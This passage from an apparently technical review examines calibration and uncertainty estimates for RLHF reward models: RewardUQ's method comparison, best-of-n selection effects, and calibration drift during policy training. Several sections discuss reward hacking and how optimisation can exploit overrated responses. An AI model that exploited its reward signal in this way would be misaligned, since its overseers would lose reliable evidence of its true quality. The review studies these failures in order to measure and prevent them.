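Both tests measured the overlap u, which depends on the means as well as on s. If s is 1 for every response, two responses 4 points apart have an overlap of 0.14 and two responses 1 point apart have one of 0.88. With half the labels reversed, the comparisons favour neither response, so the means should move together and the overlap should rise even if s never changes. The overlap could also rise this way on Japanese text if the model gives all the responses similar scores. PURM chose the right response in 96% of the pairs in the chat section, so its means there were probably far apart. Repeating the tests with s fixed at one value would show how much the predicted variance contributes.

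The comparison with the plain ensemble is also flawed. The ensemble's uncertainty is measured as the standard deviation of its five members' uncentred rewards, which could hide a real difference between familiar and unfamiliar text.

The other two papers don't test unfamiliar text in this way. Fang and colleagues define the variance as disagreement between annotators, though they discard comparisons with tied votes, which are the most disputed. Pan and colleagues test on held-out ratings from the same datasets, and acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may make the intervals unreliable. Their calibration uses the same value of m for every response, so it can't widen the intervals only for unfamiliar text.

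A more direct test would be to train one model on all the comparisons and another on all but those on one topic, then compare s on that topic. If s measures a lack of data, it should be clearly larger in the second model and shrink as the missing comparisons are added back. If s measures disagreement, it should settle at a level that depends on how often annotators differ.

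## Calibration compared side by side

The uncertainty estimates described so far are hard to compare because nearly every study used its own data, language models and measure of success. *RewardUQ* trains and tests four methods with the same procedure. It measures the quality of their uncertainty estimates without training a policy on them.

### Four methods, one procedure

All four methods give each response a reward r and an uncertainty u. The bounds on the reward are r − βu and r + βu, where β is a fixed multiplier.

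| Method | What training changes | Source of u | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | Twenty two-layer heads on a frozen backbone | Standard deviation of twenty scores | 32 billion |
| LoRA adapters | Eight adapters, each with a linear head | Standard deviation of eight scores | 4 billion |
| Dropout | The language model, by direct preference optimisation | Standard deviation of twenty implicit rewards | 4 billion |
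| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen backbone | Laplace posterior, without the curvature weights | 32 billion |

Dropout sets a random selection of the embedding's entries to zero before the output layer. Twenty such selections give twenty implicit rewards from a single trained model.

The team trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, the Tulu 3 mixture and an early Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. The backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 to 8 billion. For the final test, the team used RewardBench and weighted its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) equally.

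The team chose settings such as the learning rate using about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. They discarded settings with an expected calibration error above 0.05 or an error in the bounds above 0.01, then picked from the rest the setting with the highest ranking score, which combines accuracy and confidence.

### Confident and right, confident and wrong

A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a model makes these predictions on 100 comparisons:

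| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 |

The ranking score rewards confident predictions that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong:

score = (confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

Here the share of confident predictions among the right ones minus the share among the wrong ones is 50/84 − 4/36 = 0.48. If the factor of 0.2 were zero, only these two shares would matter, so a model with 60% accuracy could tie with one that has 80%. The team chose 0.2 as a compromise between rewarding well-placed confidence and rewarding accuracy.

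Accuracy still strongly affects the score. If the model in the example had no error bars, every prediction would count as confident and the score would be 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. A model with no error bars that was right 90 times would score 0.62. In this example, ten more points of accuracy therefore raise the score more than useful error bars do.

The choice of β also affects the comparison. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for the small heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If two responses' rewards have the same standard deviation u and independent errors, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of √2 · u, and the intervals separate once the gap exceeds 2βu. A prediction therefore counts as confident only if the gap is at least 2.8 standard deviations of the difference when β = 2, but 0.7 is enough when β = 0.5. The Bayesian head's predictions can therefore count as confident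 on much weaker evidence, especially because leaving out the curvature weights already makes its standard deviations too small.

### Why wide bounds pass

The bounds on two rewards give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. To test the lower bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts them into bins and compares the average bound in each bin with how often the responses won. A bin adds to the error only if its average bound is higher than the win rate. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.75 and the responses win 70% of the time, the bin's error is 0.05. If that bin holds 40% of the entries and no other bin has a violation, the overall error is 0.02, twice the limit for tuning. The upper bounds give the same overall error because each comparison is entered in both orders.

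If the lower bounds in that bin had averaged 0.3, the error would have been zero, so very wide bounds always give zero error. The ranking score penalizes them because wide intervals overlap, and a model with no confident predictions scores zero.

Bounds that are far too narrow can also pass. If the bounds have no width, both equal the predicted probability, and the bound error is half the ordinary calibration error. A model with a calibration error below 0.02 would therefore meet both tuning limits without any error bars. A small bound error shows that the model isn't overconfident on average within each bin, but it is weak evidence that the intervals have the right width for individual comparisons.

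### No overall winner

The Bayesian head had the best calibration in most settings, but the small heads beat it when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model affected calibration more than the choice of method did, especially for these two methods, which keep the backbone frozen.

Starting from a Skywork reward model instead of a general-purpose one raised accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and right. Because accuracy strongly influences the ranking score, these gains don't show that the error bars improved. Even so, the paper suggests that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better.

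Ranking scores levelled off as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. Their share of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than their share of confident right ones rose. The scoring formula may explain part of the levelling off. Four confident errors in 100 predictions lower the score by 0.11 points when the model is right 80 times, but by 0.14 when it is right 90 times, because there are fewer wrong predictions to divide by. In the calibration plots for two Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, however, the smaller model's probabilities clustered around 0.5, but those further from 0.5 were slightly too confident.

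For these two models, all four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 on RewardBench. The project page for *RewardUQ* says that the bound error stayed below 0.04 in all configurations, but the paper's appendix says that it was only "typically" below 0.04 and notes a sharp spike for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A calibration error of 0.1 is not negligible, since it could mean that responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning actually win 70% of the time.

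### Questions outside the comparison

*RewardUQ* trained every model on one stored dataset. Although it made a single pass over the data, it used ordinary batches and didn't compute any method's error bars while data was still arriving. It didn't train ensemble members on separate parts of the data either. Only the Bayesian head's result applies directly to data split across machines, provided they fit the head together. The comparison also leaves out Gaussian processes and learned variances.

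The team did not optimise a policy against the scores, arguing that the complications of policy training would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it can't show which method best resists reward hacking. Pan and colleagues likewise compared their intervals only on held-out ratings.

### What selection does to calibration

In a benchmark, someone else has chosen the responses. In best-of-n, the reward model's own scores choose them. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what this means for calibration. Let u be a response's position in the score ranking for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The expected quality of the selected response is

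V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and almost 100% for n = 1,000.

Suppose a model predicts whether answers are correct and is perfectly calibrated except on the 1% of answers it scores highest. It gives those an average probability of 0.9, but only 20% are correct. On randomly sampled answers, its calibration error is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, which would easily pass the tuning rule in *RewardUQ*. On answers selected as the best of 64, the error is about 0.33.

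A reward model that is calibrated at every score for every prompt stays calibrated on the responses that best-of-n selects, because selection changes how often each score occurs but not the average quality of responses with that score. A benchmark average can't show that a model meets this condition, because so few of the benchmark's responses have the highest scores.

A reward model can overrate the response it scores highest even if its errors average zero over all responses. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have mean zero, standard deviation s and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most s · √(2 log K). For K = 64 this limit is 2.9s, so the selected response's average error could fall outside a two-standard-deviation interval that covers 95% of random responses.

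Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the eighth of responses that the reward model scored highest was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. When Eurus-RM-7B chose the program, the share of correct programs peaked with two to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, choosing the highest-scoring of several programs was worse than picking one at random.

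Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the measure of top scores at predicting where limiting n would help, so standard benchmarks have some use in finding vulnerable reward models. But these tests only went up to n = 32, and a problem confined to the top 0.1% of scores would hardly show up until n reaches the hundreds.

Policy training applies far more pressure. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective also only reweights responses by their scores, but the reweighting can be drastic. Suppose the starting model writes one kind of response once in 10,000 times, the reward model overrates that kind by 1 point, and all responses would otherwise score the same. With a KL weight of 0.1, this kind would make up about 69% of the optimal policy's responses. A random sample of 1,000 responses from the starting model would have a 90% chance of containing none of this kind.

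Real training only approximates this optimum, and it can change the mix of responses at a given score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the subject, compares the problem to adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence which data the analyst looks at next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given the search's history so far. They warn that this condition can fail during policy training.

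### Measuring calibration during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measured a judge's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer. It reads a mathematics problem and a solution, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 answers from four other language models, then kept them fixed. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, using the judge's probability as the reward, and checked the policy's 25,600 answers against an answer key.

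They repeated the experiment with a second judge built on the same language model, which took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

| Answers | Calibration error, added output layer | Calibration error, next-word predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set used to fit the calibration | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| The policy's own, during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |

The two judges looked similar on the fixed answers, but one had nearly twice the other's error on the policy's answers. The move to a different model's answers probably caused most of the error. Optimisation doesn't seem to be the cause, because a policy exploiting its judge would have pushed the reward above the true accuracy. For the judge with the added layer, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the other judge's average was also too low throughout.

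Changing the problems had a similar effect. When a policy trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly got wrong, the judge with the added layer became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were, and its calibration error rose to 0.11. It still ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 89% of the time. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training, so again there was no sign of growing exploitation.

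These results are encouraging but narrow. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, and each policy comes from a single training run. The optimisation was also mild, raising accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 72.2% to 76.8%. The judge predicts whether an answer is correct, which is more clear-cut than which of two answers people prefer. It also gives no separate estimate of its own uncertainty.

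The policy's confidence in its own answers is separate from the reward model's calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes the policy overconfident. This can happen even if the reward is exactly right.

One response to drift is to recalibrate during training. *C-GRPO* (2026) recomputes its thresholds at regular intervals and derives a limit on how outdated they can become between updates. This limit grows with the square root of the number of steps between updates, so waiting four times as long would double it and cut the work of recalibration to a quarter. The derivation assumes that the policy changes smoothly, and the limit is not a measurement of how far calibration drifts.

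*SetGRPO* (2026) uses a fixed rule to screen unreliable training signals, and reports no abrupt change in the rule's behaviour at checks after 100, 250 and 500 steps. However, each check used the same groups of responses and recalculated only how the current policy would learn from them, so the checks couldn't reveal errors on new kinds of response that the policy had started to write.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. In mathematics, an answer key can supply these labels. Recalibrating a reward model for human preferences would require annotators to compare the current policy's responses each time, and a frequency estimated from 100 comparisons has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.
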